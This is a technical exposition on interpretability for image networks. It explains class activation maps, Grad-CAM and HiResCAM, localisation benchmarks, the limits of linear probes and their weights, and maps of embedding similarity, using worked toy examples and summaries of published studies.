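### A grid cell is not a piece of the image

A class activation map gives the exact contribution of each cell in the feature grid to the class score. Overlaying the map on the photograph adds the assumption that each cell's features represent the pixels beneath it.

If each layer takes a weighted sum of three neighbours along a single row of pixels, a cell depends on three pixels after one layer, five after two and seven after three. Two adjacent cells in the third layer therefore share six of their seven pixels. With equal filter weights, the seven pixels contribute to a cell in the proportions 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1, so the middle three supply 19/27 of the total, or about 70%.

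A cell's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. In a ResNet-50, the receptive field is more than 400 pixels across and the image is only 224 pixels wide, so nearly every cell could in principle respond to every pixel. In this simple example, the influence tapers away from the middle of the field, which is why a blob on a heatmap is often in roughly the right place. But trained filters don't have equal weights, so their influence may not taper the same way.

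In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compared their heatmap, made from the feature grid, with a map made from the pixels. To make the pixel map, they covered one small part of a photograph of a cat and a dog at a time and recorded how the "tiger cat" score changed. They judged the two maps very similar, though the pixel map depended on the size of the mask. They tried masks from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and preferred 35×35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

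The edges of the image cause a separate problem. A filter centred on the border needs neighbours that don't exist, and networks commonly fill the gap with zeros, which is called padding. Apply the three-neighbour filter to a blank row of seven ones:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
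| Layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

The input is the same everywhere, but by the third layer each value indicates how far its cell is from the nearest edge. In a 7×7 grid, 24 of the 49 cells are on the border.

This is probably how Islam and colleagues' ResNet-18 could predict a picture's position from its pooled channels. Without borders, moving the picture by whole grid cells would leave the channel averages unchanged. A probe can use the same cue. If the sky is at the top of most training photographs, a probe for "sky" may put some weight on channels that mark the top edge, and its map will then be bright along that edge even where the picture shows a brick wall.

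### Grad-CAM

Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers of older networks with average pooling before they could draw their maps. Selvaraju and colleagues devised Grad-CAM to avoid this replacement. It needs only the gradient, the rate at which a class score changes as one number in the grid changes.

The procedure runs the image through the network, stores a feature grid (usually the last), and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every number in it. For each channel $k$ it averages the gradient over all locations to get one weight:

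$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial s}{\partial f_{i,k}} .$$

It then adds up the channels with these weights and replaces negative results with zero:

$$g_i=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k f_{i,k}\Big).$$

In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient of the class score with respect to channel $k$ is $w_k/n$ at every location, so its average is also $\alpha_k=w_k/n$. For "terrier" this gives (0, 0.5, −0.25). The map before clipping is (1.5, 0.25, −0.5, −0.25), a quarter of the class activation map, and rescaling the colours removes this factor. A Grad-CAM heatmap from the last grid of an ordinary ResNet is therefore a class activation map with its negative values set to zero, and it has the same softmax ambiguity.

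Clipping hides the evidence against a class, but it helps locate objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the share of ImageNet pictures in which their method failed to name and locate the object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Ignoring the sign of the gradients lowered the original failure rate slightly, to 58.19%. As they point out, most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test barely penalises a map that confuses evidence for one class with evidence for another.

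If a network doesn't pool its features, averaging the gradients can make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong location. Suppose a network flattens the toy grid and computes a class score by multiplying channel 1 at location *a* by 4, ignoring everything else. The score is 4. The gradients for channel 1 are (4, 0, 0, 0), which average to 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by 1 and produces (1, 0, 6, 1). This map peaks at *c*, which the score doesn't use.

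Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed a simple repair, which is to skip the averaging and multiply each number by its own gradient:

$$h_i=\sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial f_{i,k}}\,f_{i,k} .$$

In the example, this gives (4, 0, 0, 0), the correct result. They prove that for any convolutional network ending in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM's values at the last grid add up to the class score minus the bias. With average pooling, HiResCAM gives the same map as the class activation map. They claim no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, and they knew of no gradient method that had one.

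The HiResCAM paper tested the effect of Grad-CAM's averaging by training variants of two standard networks that end in one fully connected layer without pooling, then comparing the methods on 1,449 photographs of everyday objects. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes. HiResCAM's error was zero, as the proof guarantees, so that result adds no evidence. The 3,750 judgements by crowd workers, who saw pairs of maps without knowing which method had made them, are more informative. For most classes, the workers more often called the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of the judgements called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger and 14% called HiResCAM's bigger. For potted plants, the figures were 22% and 68%.

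So the less accurate map was often more pleasing. It also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines, scoring 31.8% against 29.1% on one network and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other. Draelos and Carin reject such overlap as a test of an explanation. They also show chest scans in which Grad-CAM makes it look as if a network detected lung abnormalities from the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs.

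Their guarantee covers locations in the grid and one class's score. Those locations still don't correspond to distinct regions of pixels, because their receptive fields overlap, and Setpal and Liu prove that the softmax ambiguity applies to HiResCAM itself.

### How well the maps find objects

Zhou and colleagues tested their maps on ImageNet by drawing a box around the largest connected region above 20% of the map's maximum. The network made five predictions per image, each with a box, and the image counted as an error unless at least one prediction had the right class and an accurate enough box. The error rates below, in percent, are for versions of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014.

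| Network and map | Classification error | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt, 14×14 grid, average pooling | 13.2 | 43.00 |
| Rebuilt, max pooling | 13.9 | 45.26 |
| Original, 7×7 grid | 11.3 | 49.34 |
| Original, pixel gradients instead of the map | 11.3 | 50.55 |

The original network was better at naming objects and worse at finding them, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its coarser grid.

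Their best-known result is a test-set error of 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an older network trained with bounding boxes. It used extra rules for choosing several tight and loose boxes per image, which were adopted because they had helped on the validation set. Without them the error was 42.9%, so the rules closed two thirds of the gap to AlexNet. A GoogLeNet trained with bounding boxes reached 26.7%.

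Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM had a lower localization error than the class activation map when the network was allowed one guess per image (56.51% against 57.20%). Grad-CAM used an unmodified VGG-16, while the class activation map used a version rebuilt for pooling, which lowered its classification accuracy by three points. Among the images that each network classified correctly, Grad-CAM's box was good enough in about 62% of cases and the class activation map's in about 64%, so Grad-CAM's advantage came from the better classifier.

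Over the next few years researchers tried to make the maps cover whole objects instead of their most distinctive parts, for instance by hiding pieces of the training images so that the network had to use the rest. Reported accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on birds and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) doubted these gains in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. The usual fixed threshold favoured methods that spread their values out, even if their boxes were no better at the best threshold. Researchers had also tuned their settings using true boxes, sometimes from the test set, although the task was supposed to be done without them.

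They tried 30 random settings for each of six methods, the original and five successors, on three networks and three datasets, and chose among the settings using the same small set of annotated images. They scored each map at its best threshold. The table gives averages over the networks. For ImageNet and the birds, it shows the percentage of correct boxes. For OpenImages, a collection of varied photographs, it shows a score out of 100 for how well the map ranks object pixels above background.

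| | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blob in the centre of every image | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| Class activation map | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best successor on that dataset | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Model trained on the annotated images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

No successor improved on the class activation map by more than 0.2 points across all three datasets. The bottom row shows that the few annotated images everyone used for tuning would have been more useful as training data. The top row shows how well a method can do by guessing the middle of the image, where photographers tend to put the subject.

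Choe and colleagues also explain why labels alone can't solve the problem. If water is stronger evidence of a duck than the duck's feet are, an accurate map of the evidence gives the water a higher score than the feet, and no threshold can separate the bird from its background.

Papers on newer methods continue to report gains. *Region-CAM* (2025) claims better bounding boxes on a VGG-16 than Grad-CAM and two methods derived from it, at every threshold tested. Oh and Noh instead draw the maps from a second classifier, trained on the frozen network's features with an independent yes-or-no output for each class in place of the softmax. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet objects located when the true class is given.

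| Network | Map | Original classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CAM | 59.54 | 59.57 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 49.02 | 59.43 |
| ResNet-50 | CAM | 60.80 | 62.68 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 55.28 | 53.61 |
| InceptionV3 | CAM | 57.69 | 60.12 |
| InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM | 46.35 | 45.18 |

One of the six cases improved greatly, two improved modestly, and two got worse. Choe and colleagues recommend a measure for boxes that picks the best threshold and averages over three degrees of strictness. On that measure, all six improved, five of them by less than 1.5 points. The CAM and Grad-CAM rows can't be compared with each other because the networks behind them differ in classification accuracy, by almost five points for ResNet-50.

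For the CAM rows, the second classifier is a set of linear probes. Its maps avoid the softmax ambiguity, but they show how each location contributes to the probes' scores. The label comes from the original classifier, whose weights may be quite different.

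## What the weights of a linear probe mean

Projecting a linear probe's weights onto the feature grid divides the probe's score exactly among the locations. But the probe isn't part of the network, so the map explains the network only if the weights reflect something the network computes and uses.

### Probing every layer

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes to monitor a network from the inside. At each layer they fitted a separate linear classifier, followed by a softmax, to predict the classes the network was trained on. The probes passed no training signal back into the network, and Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers placed at many points.

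They probed a small network for handwritten digits and two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. Some layers have hundreds of thousands of features or more, which is too many for a practical probe. For Inception v3 they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen features, and for ResNet-50 they averaged each channel over locations. The table shows the ResNet-50 probes' error on validation images by the number of channels each probe received.

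| Channels | Blocks | Error after first block | Error after last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 94% | 88% |
| 512 | 4 | 87% | 76% |
| 1,024 | 6 | 77% | 51% |
| 2,048 | 3 | 41% | 31% |

Later probes have more channels, which may explain part of the improvement. But the error also fell within each row, where the number of channels stays the same.

Probe accuracy can rise with depth even though no layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked. Deeper layers rearrange the information so that a weighted sum can pick out the class. Probe accuracy measures how easy the information is to read with a weighted sum, so a probe that fails doesn't prove that the information is missing.

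### Decodable information may go unused

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information either. Alain and Bengio also probed their digit network before training, when its weights were random and it had not learned to recognise digits. The probes' error still dropped from 8% to 2% across the layers.

The same gap can appear in trained networks. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines methods that make a network forget one class, using a ResNet-18 and the CIFAR-10 photographs. After several of these methods, the network performed poorly on the forgotten class, but a new linear layer trained on its frozen features could still recognise it. A probe map for that class might therefore highlight the right object even though the network rarely predicts that class.

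### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself, with little help from the way the network organises its features. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

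| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise random tags nearly as well as it predicts real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

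*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses a simpler control, shuffling the training labels of ImageNet probes, and reports test accuracies between 0.02% and 0.20%, where chance is 0.1%. A score well above chance would mean that the true labels were still reaching the probe. But this control can't measure memorisation as Hewitt and Liang's does. In theirs, a word keeps its random tag when it recurs in a new sentence, so a probe can recall the tag. A new photograph has no memorised label to recall, so any probe should score near chance.

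A closer equivalent would be to give each ImageNet class a random yes-or-no label and test the probe on new photographs of the same classes. Even a linear probe might do well. The average embeddings of 1,000 classes in a 2,048-channel network are normally linearly independent, so some set of weights classifies all 1,000 averages correctly, whatever the labels. A probe for "man-made object" could likewise succeed by memorising which classes are man-made.

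Neither control detects a probe that has learned something that often accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on ResNet-50 features for 148 kinds of object. For "horse", for example, they collected photographs without horses that the probe had misclassified as horse pictures, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other photographs without horses. The second probes were trained without any pictures of the concept, but detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

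The two kinds of probe also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction). This is weaker evidence than the 74% figure, because the second probe was trained on examples selected using the first. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend spatial maps of the probe as one way to catch the problem. For example, if the map for a "horse" probe highlights fences, the probe is faulty.

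### Removing what the probe reads

To test whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers can remove it from the features and let the rest of the network run. The simplest method subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along the probe's weights:

$$z' = z-\frac{w\cdot z}{w\cdot w}\,w .$$

In the toy grid, the embedding is (2, 1, 1) and the "grass" probe has the weights (0, 0, 1), so removing the grass direction gives (2, 1, 0). The "dog" score, with weights (0, 1, 0), stays at 1, while the "terrier" score, with weights (0, 2, −1), rises from 1 to 2. Both classifiers receive the same decodable information about grass, but only the "terrier" classifier uses it, as evidence against a terrier.

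*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) used a probe on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, to judge whether two patch tokens came from the same object. Because this is a relation between two tokens, the probe multiplied their features instead of taking one weighted sum. It was right for 90.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". Removing this same-object signal from the model's activations made the model worse at downstream tasks, which is evidence that the model uses it.

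It is less certain exactly what they removed. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) applied the same kind of probe to DINOv3, a successor model. The probe linked two patches on the same large object with probability 0.74 when they were at most three patches apart, but 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. A signal labelled "same object" thus partly reflects how close the patches are, and removing it may also disrupt information about distance.

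Removing directions also needs a control, because almost any damage to a network can hurt its performance. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) removed the directions in a small model that encoded the value of a sum, and the model's accuracy at addition fell from 100% to 0.13%. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

A null result is harder to interpret. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) removed two features from a language model until probes could predict them no better than chance. This had no apparent effect on the model's task performance, although the test data were designed to depend on those two features. The model may have used them in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

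### Weights that cancel noise

A probe's individual weights can be misleading even when the probe uses the right information. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why this happens in classifiers trained on brain recordings, and the argument applies equally to image embeddings.

Suppose a probe should detect a dog. Pooled channel 1 contains the dog signal $s$ plus noise $n$, and pooled channel 2 contains only the same noise:

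$$z_1=s+n,\qquad z_2=n .$$

The weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly, because $z_1-z_2=s$. Channel 2's weight has the same magnitude as channel 1's, although channel 2 contains no information about dogs.

A channel that is almost uncorrelated with the class can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and channel 2 alone has 0.04. The best linear classifier combines them with weights in the proportion 1 to 2 and reaches a correlation of 0.92. The large weight on channel 2 cancels noise that the two channels share.

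The noise may enter the two channels at different places on a heatmap. Suppose the dog is at *a* and the noise is sunlight, which channel 1 picks up as glare in the sky at *b* and channel 2 as bright ground at *c*.

| | Feature vector | Map with dog | Map without dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (dog) | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| *b* (sky) | (12, 0) | 12 | 12 |
| *c* (ground) | (0, 12) | −12 | −12 |
| *d* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
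| Average | (4, 3) | 1 | 0 |

The two strongest blobs appear whether or not there is a dog, and they cancel in the score. On a duller day, with 2 instead of 12, the score would be the same but the dog would be the brightest spot. Clipping negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does, would make the map more misleading because it would hide the blob at *c* that cancels the one at *b*.

The map still describes the probe correctly, since setting the feature vector at *b* to zero would lower the score from 1 to −2. But it would mislead someone trying to find where the network encodes the dog, because it highlights the sky.

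### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a classifier's weights, which they call a filter, from a pattern, which shows how strongly each channel reflects the signal. For a single probe with score $\hat{s}=w\cdot z$, their conversion is

$$a=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z,\hat{s})}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})}=\frac{\Sigma_z w}{w^{\top}\Sigma_z w},$$

where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings over a set of images. In the dog example $\hat{s}=s$. If sunlight is unrelated to dogs, channel 1 has covariance $\operatorname{Var}(s)$ with the score and channel 2 has covariance zero. The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly identifies the channel that carries the signal.

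The conversion assumes that each embedding is the signal multiplied by a fixed pattern, plus noise uncorrelated with the extracted signal. It also assumes that the probe has extracted the right signal. If people mostly photograph dogs on sunny days, channel 2 gets a positive pattern value even though it does not respond to dogs. In general, weights can be used as patterns only if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

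In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested the conversion on image networks. For a yes-or-no concept, the pattern points along the difference between the average features of images with and without the concept. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on skin photographs, to measure how the features changed when only the concept changed. In every convolutional layer of a VGG-16, on three datasets, patterns matched the true direction of this change better than filters did. As expected, filters were better at separating the two groups of images, because classifiers are trained to do that.

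But a pattern doesn't fix the heatmap. Projecting the pattern (1, 0) onto the grid in the dog example gives 4, 12, 0 and 0. This removes the blob on the ground, but the sky is still three times as bright as the dog because channel 1 responds to both. The values also average 4, which isn't the probe's score. The conversion identifies channels that carry the signal, but a channel can carry signal at one location and noise at another.

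Patterns do help with removal tests. Removing the probe's direction (1, −1) from the embedding $(s+n,\,n)$ leaves

$$\left(\tfrac{s}{2}+n,\ \tfrac{s}{2}+n\right).$$

The old probe now scores zero on every image, but the dog signal is still present in both channels, and a refitted probe can partly recover it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Removing the refitted probe's direction too would delete the whole embedding, including the noise. In large language models, repeated removal can delete hundreds of dimensions, and *LEACE* (2023) warns that it is then difficult to attribute the damage to the concept. Here, subtracting the original probe's score times the pattern from the original embedding instead removes the signal and leaves the noise intact: $(s+n,\,n)-s\,(1,0)=(n,\,n)$.

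### Equally accurate probes with different maps

When channels are correlated, many sets of weights can work equally well. Suppose channel 1 responds to a dog's head and channel 2 to its tail, and the two channels have equal pooled values in every training image. In one photograph, the head gives 8 in channel 1 at *a*, the tail gives 8 in channel 2 at *d*, and all other activations are zero, so the embedding is (2, 2).

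| Weights | Map at *a* (head) | Map at *d* (tail) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| (½, ½) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, −1) | 16 | −8 | 2 |

For any given training image, all four probes produce the same score, but one map shows only the head, another only the tail, and the last shows the tail as evidence against a dog. The choice of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, determines which probe the researcher gets. A penalty on the squares of the weights selects (½, ½). A penalty on their absolute values is equal for the first three probes, and if the channels differ slightly, it tends to keep one channel and give the other zero weight.

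In practice, different weights can often fit a probe's training data equally well. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had 100 training images per concept, with far more features than images, and a linear classifier could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts. Two standard training algorithms can then produce quite different weights. Pahde and colleagues also found that filters depend on the strength of the penalty and on the random seed, especially with little data.

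Refitting the probe on resampled data shows how much of a map to trust. A researcher samples the original images with replacement to make, say, 50 new training sets, and fits a probe to each. Each probe produces a map of the same photograph, and the mean and standard deviation at each location show which blobs persist across the maps. If half the probes in the example had the weights (1, 0) and half had (0, 1), the head would have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4, so it would be unwise to rely on any single map. The researcher should also record each probe's accuracy on held-out images, so that the maps compared come from equally good probes.

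The researcher should also vary the penalty. With the squared penalty, every resampled dataset in the example would give (½, ½), so the map would look stable only because the penalty always breaks the tie the same way. A stable map can still mislead, since the sky and ground blobs in the earlier example would also remain after resampling.

A probe's maps can be easier to compare across networks than its weights. According to *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), separately trained networks may arrange the same features along different axes, which makes their probe weights hard to compare directly. If one network's features are a rotation of the other's, rotating the probe in the same way leaves its output unchanged at each location, so the two maps would match even if the weights looked unrelated.

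### Concepts without a single direction

A linear probe also assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction in feature space, but that direction may depend on context. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) consider a probe trained to tell red squares from red circles and then tested on blue ones. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine similarity between the square-versus-circle directions for the two colours. If the average blue square and the average blue circle are four standard deviations apart along their own direction, and the standard deviation is the same along the probe's direction, their formula gives an error of about 2% when $\alpha=1$, 16% when $\alpha=0.5$, and 50% when $\alpha=0$. A map made from the red-trained probe would likewise become less reliable on blue shapes as $\alpha$ falls.

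In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) question the single direction more deeply. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the tokens of a DINOv2 model, which have 768 numbers each. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each token as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 32,000 directions, which they call concepts, and each token used about eight. The sums accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the tokens.

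Classifiers trained on these features relied partly on concepts that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere", which are active everywhere except on the object. A probe with a large positive weight on such a concept would produce a map bright on the background and dark on the object, and a viewer could easily conclude that the object had no effect on the probe's output.

Fel and colleagues found that the dictionary's entries are further from perpendicular than they would be if concepts were nearly independent directions. They also found that the tokens of one image form a connected, low-dimensional set, even after they removed information about position. They propose that a token is a sum of several mixtures, for example one that places it near "rabbit" among animals and another near "brown" among colours. This fits how transformers work, since each attention head computes a weighted average and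 the layer adds up the results. On this view, a concept is a bounded region around typical examples.

A linear probe works better for concepts at the end of a direction than for those in the middle. If colour ran along a line from black at 0 to orange at 10, with brown between 4 and 6, a probe could find orange by giving higher values higher scores. It couldn't isolate brown, because any score that rises from black to brown keeps rising towards orange. A token at 30 would also score three times as high as a typical orange token at 10 without being any more orange, so the highest-scoring place on the map may not be the best example of the concept.

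Fel and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence comes mainly from one model. They also required every dictionary entry to be a mixture of real activations, which may itself have made the entries more alike. Linear probes on DINOv2 work well for many purposes, so single directions must be at least a useful approximation. If the hypothesis is right, a map of how close each patch token is to known examples would suit some concepts better than a projection onto one direction.

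## Maps of the similarity between two embeddings

A class activation map divides a class score among locations, but many networks have no classes. Photo search and face recognition compare embeddings directly, usually by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) shows how to divide this similarity among the locations of an image.

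### A second embedding in place of class weights

Let $z$ be the average-pooled embedding of one image and $z'$ the embedding of another. Writing $z$ as the average of its feature vectors gives

$$\cos(z,z')=\frac{z\cdot z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f_i\cdot z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|} .$$

The derivation is the same as for the class activation map, with $z'$ in place of the class weights. The lengths are the same at every location, so leaving them out doesn't change how the heatmap looks. The table compares the toy grid with a second embedding, (0, 3, 1), and with its own embedding, (2, 1, 1).

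| | Feature vector | Compared with (0, 3, 1) | Compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (1, 3, 0) | 9 | 5 |
| *b* | (0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| *c* | (6, 0, 2) | 2 | 14 |
| *d* | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Average | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 6 |

The averages, 4 and 6, are the two dot products. The peak moves from *a* to *c*, although the image and the network are the same. The parts of an image that an embedding "attends to" therefore depend on what the embedding is compared with. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) gives an example with a photograph of a dog and a car. Its map highlights the car when the reference picture shows a car, and the dog when the reference picture shows a dog.

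Swapping the roles of the two images gives a map of the second one. Akbarnejad, Bigras and Ray (2021), in *GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks*, drew maps in both directions between a test picture and the ten training pictures nearest to it. For one picture of a dog, they found that the maps highlighted a collar, a baby beside the dog and a human finger, and concluded that the classifier's decisions were unreliable. But they computed the similarities with a second model, fitted to reproduce the classifier's outputs. Two models can give the same outputs and still compare images differently, so the maps are only indirect evidence about the classifier.

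### Comparing an image with itself

The self-comparison map needs no second picture. Its value at location $i$ is

$$f_i\cdot z=\sum_k z_k f_{i,k},$$

so it weights each channel by its pooled value and then adds up the channels. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Transfer Based Fine-Grained Visual Classification*, use the same recipe with a mean over channels instead of a sum, and call the result a spatial attention map. In the toy grid this divides 5, 2, 14 and 3 by three, which leaves the heatmap unchanged.

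For a pooled embedding, this map has an advantage over squared channel sums, which reflect differences that pooling erases. When an embedding is compared with itself, the map's values always average to the embedding's squared length. The map still depends on the scale of each channel, but this is less of a problem here than in a classifier, whose weights can compensate for any change of scale. A search system that compares raw embeddings has no such weights, so rescaling a channel changes which pictures count as similar.

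Zhang and colleagues assume that the bright regions of a map are the discriminative parts of an object and the dark regions are background. They trained several networks, one after another, to recognise bird species. Each new network was penalised for bright regions wherever the earlier networks' maps were especially bright or especially dark. Five such networks together reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for five trained without the penalty. The gain suggests that the networks learned slightly more varied features, but it doesn't test the assumption about bright regions. Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM for their own illustrations of what the networks had learned.

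### The lengths of the embeddings

The split treats the lengths of the embeddings as fixed, but the length of $z$ depends on the same feature vectors, so setting one of them to zero changes both the dot product and the length. The cosine between (2, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 1) is 0.516. The table gives its split across locations and the cosine that remains after removing each location.

| | Share of the cosine | Cosine without this location |
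|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.290 | 0.272 |
| *b* | 0.129 | 0.419 |
| *c* | 0.065 | 0.904 |
| *d* | 0.032 | 0.551 |

Location *c* has a small positive share, yet removing it raises the similarity from 0.516 to 0.904. Most of its feature vector lies in channel 1, where the second embedding is zero, so *c* lengthens the first embedding without bringing it closer to the second. The split can't show this because neither embedding has negative entries in a standard ResNet, so no location can have a negative share.

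Multiplying each feature by the gradient of the full cosine takes the length into account. The value at location $i$ is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{f_i\cdot z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}-\cos(z,z')\,\frac{f_i\cdot z}{\|z\|^2}\right),$$

which subtracts a multiple of the self-comparison map. For the toy grid this gives 0.183, 0.086, −0.237 and −0.032, and the signs now match the effects of removal. But these values add up to zero, as they always will, because making every feature vector 1% longer leaves the cosine unchanged.

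*HiLRP* (2026), a method for tracing a transformer's output back to pixels, explains the similarity between an image and its mirror image without using labels. It holds the embeddings' lengths fixed so that the pixel values can add up to the similarity. This is reasonable for dividing up a score, but finding what makes two pictures less alike requires including the gradient of the length.

### Max pooling

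Like the class activation map, the formula $f_i\cdot z'$ doesn't hold for max pooling. Stylianou and colleagues replace the feature grid with a surrogate that keeps each channel's largest value where it occurred and sets everything else to zero. If several locations tie, they share the value equally. The surrogate vectors add up to the max-pooled embedding, so the similarity again splits exactly across locations.

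For the toy grid, the surrogate has (0, 3, 0) at *a*, (6, 0, 2) at *c*, and zeros at *b* and *d*. If the second max-pooled embedding is also (0, 3, 1), the map is 9 at *a*, 2 at *c*, and 0 at *b* and *d*. These values add up to the dot product, 11.

The values don't predict how the similarity would change if a location were removed, even if the dot product isn't divided by the lengths. Without *a*, the largest value in channel 2 would be the 1 at *b*, so the dot product would fall by 6, not 9.

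### Faces, landmarks and hotel rooms

Earlier displays of similarity showed boxes around the regions where the ten most important channels were active. To check how much this leaves out, Stylianou and colleagues used a face-recognition network to compare 1,000 random pairs of pictures from the same class. On average, the ten strongest of its 512 channels supplied less than 30% of the similarity. Ten channels are only 2% of the total, so the similarity is far from evenly spread, but a display limited to them omits most of it.

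The evidence for what the maps mean is mostly visual. In one example, the network produced similar embeddings for two rooms in different hotels, and the maps highlighted light fixtures on both headboards. The fixtures are a plausible reason for the wrong match, but the paper doesn't report testing this by painting them out and recomputing the similarity.

Stylianou and colleagues also trained the same face-recognition design with average pooling and with max pooling. For one query picture, the average-pooled network's map highlighted the glasses, while the max-pooled network's map concentrated more on the shape of the eyebrows. The highlighted regions were larger with average pooling. Some of that difference must come from the formulas, since the surrogate grid used for max pooling keeps only the maximum values. The comparison therefore can't show how much the two networks' learned features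 differ.

The maps have two further uses. Adding up the values within part of a query image, such as an archway, gives that part's contribution to each match, so a search can rank images by the archway alone. Adding together the maps that compare an image with each of the other members of its class gives a map for the class. In one class of landmark images, these maps highlighted a clock on a façade.

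### Matching pairs of regions

A map of one image shows how much each location contributes, but not which part of the other image it matches. If two photographs each contain a dog and a car, the two maps could highlight all four objects even if the network had matched each dog with the other picture's car. Expanding both embeddings keeps the matches separate:

$$z\cdot z'=\frac{1}{n\,n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n'} f_i\cdot f'_j .$$

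Each term corresponds to a pair of locations. Suppose the second image also has four locations, with (0, 12, 0) at *p*, (0, 0, 4) at *q*, and zeros elsewhere. Its embedding is then (0, 3, 1).

| | With *p* | With *q* | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| *b* | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| *c* | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| *d* | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The last column is the earlier single-image map. The pairs show that *a* matches only *p*, while *b* matches both. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, argues that explanations of single features aren't enough for similarity models because the two embeddings multiply each other. This is true when explaining both inputs together, but if one embedding is held fixed, the single-image split of the dot product is exact.

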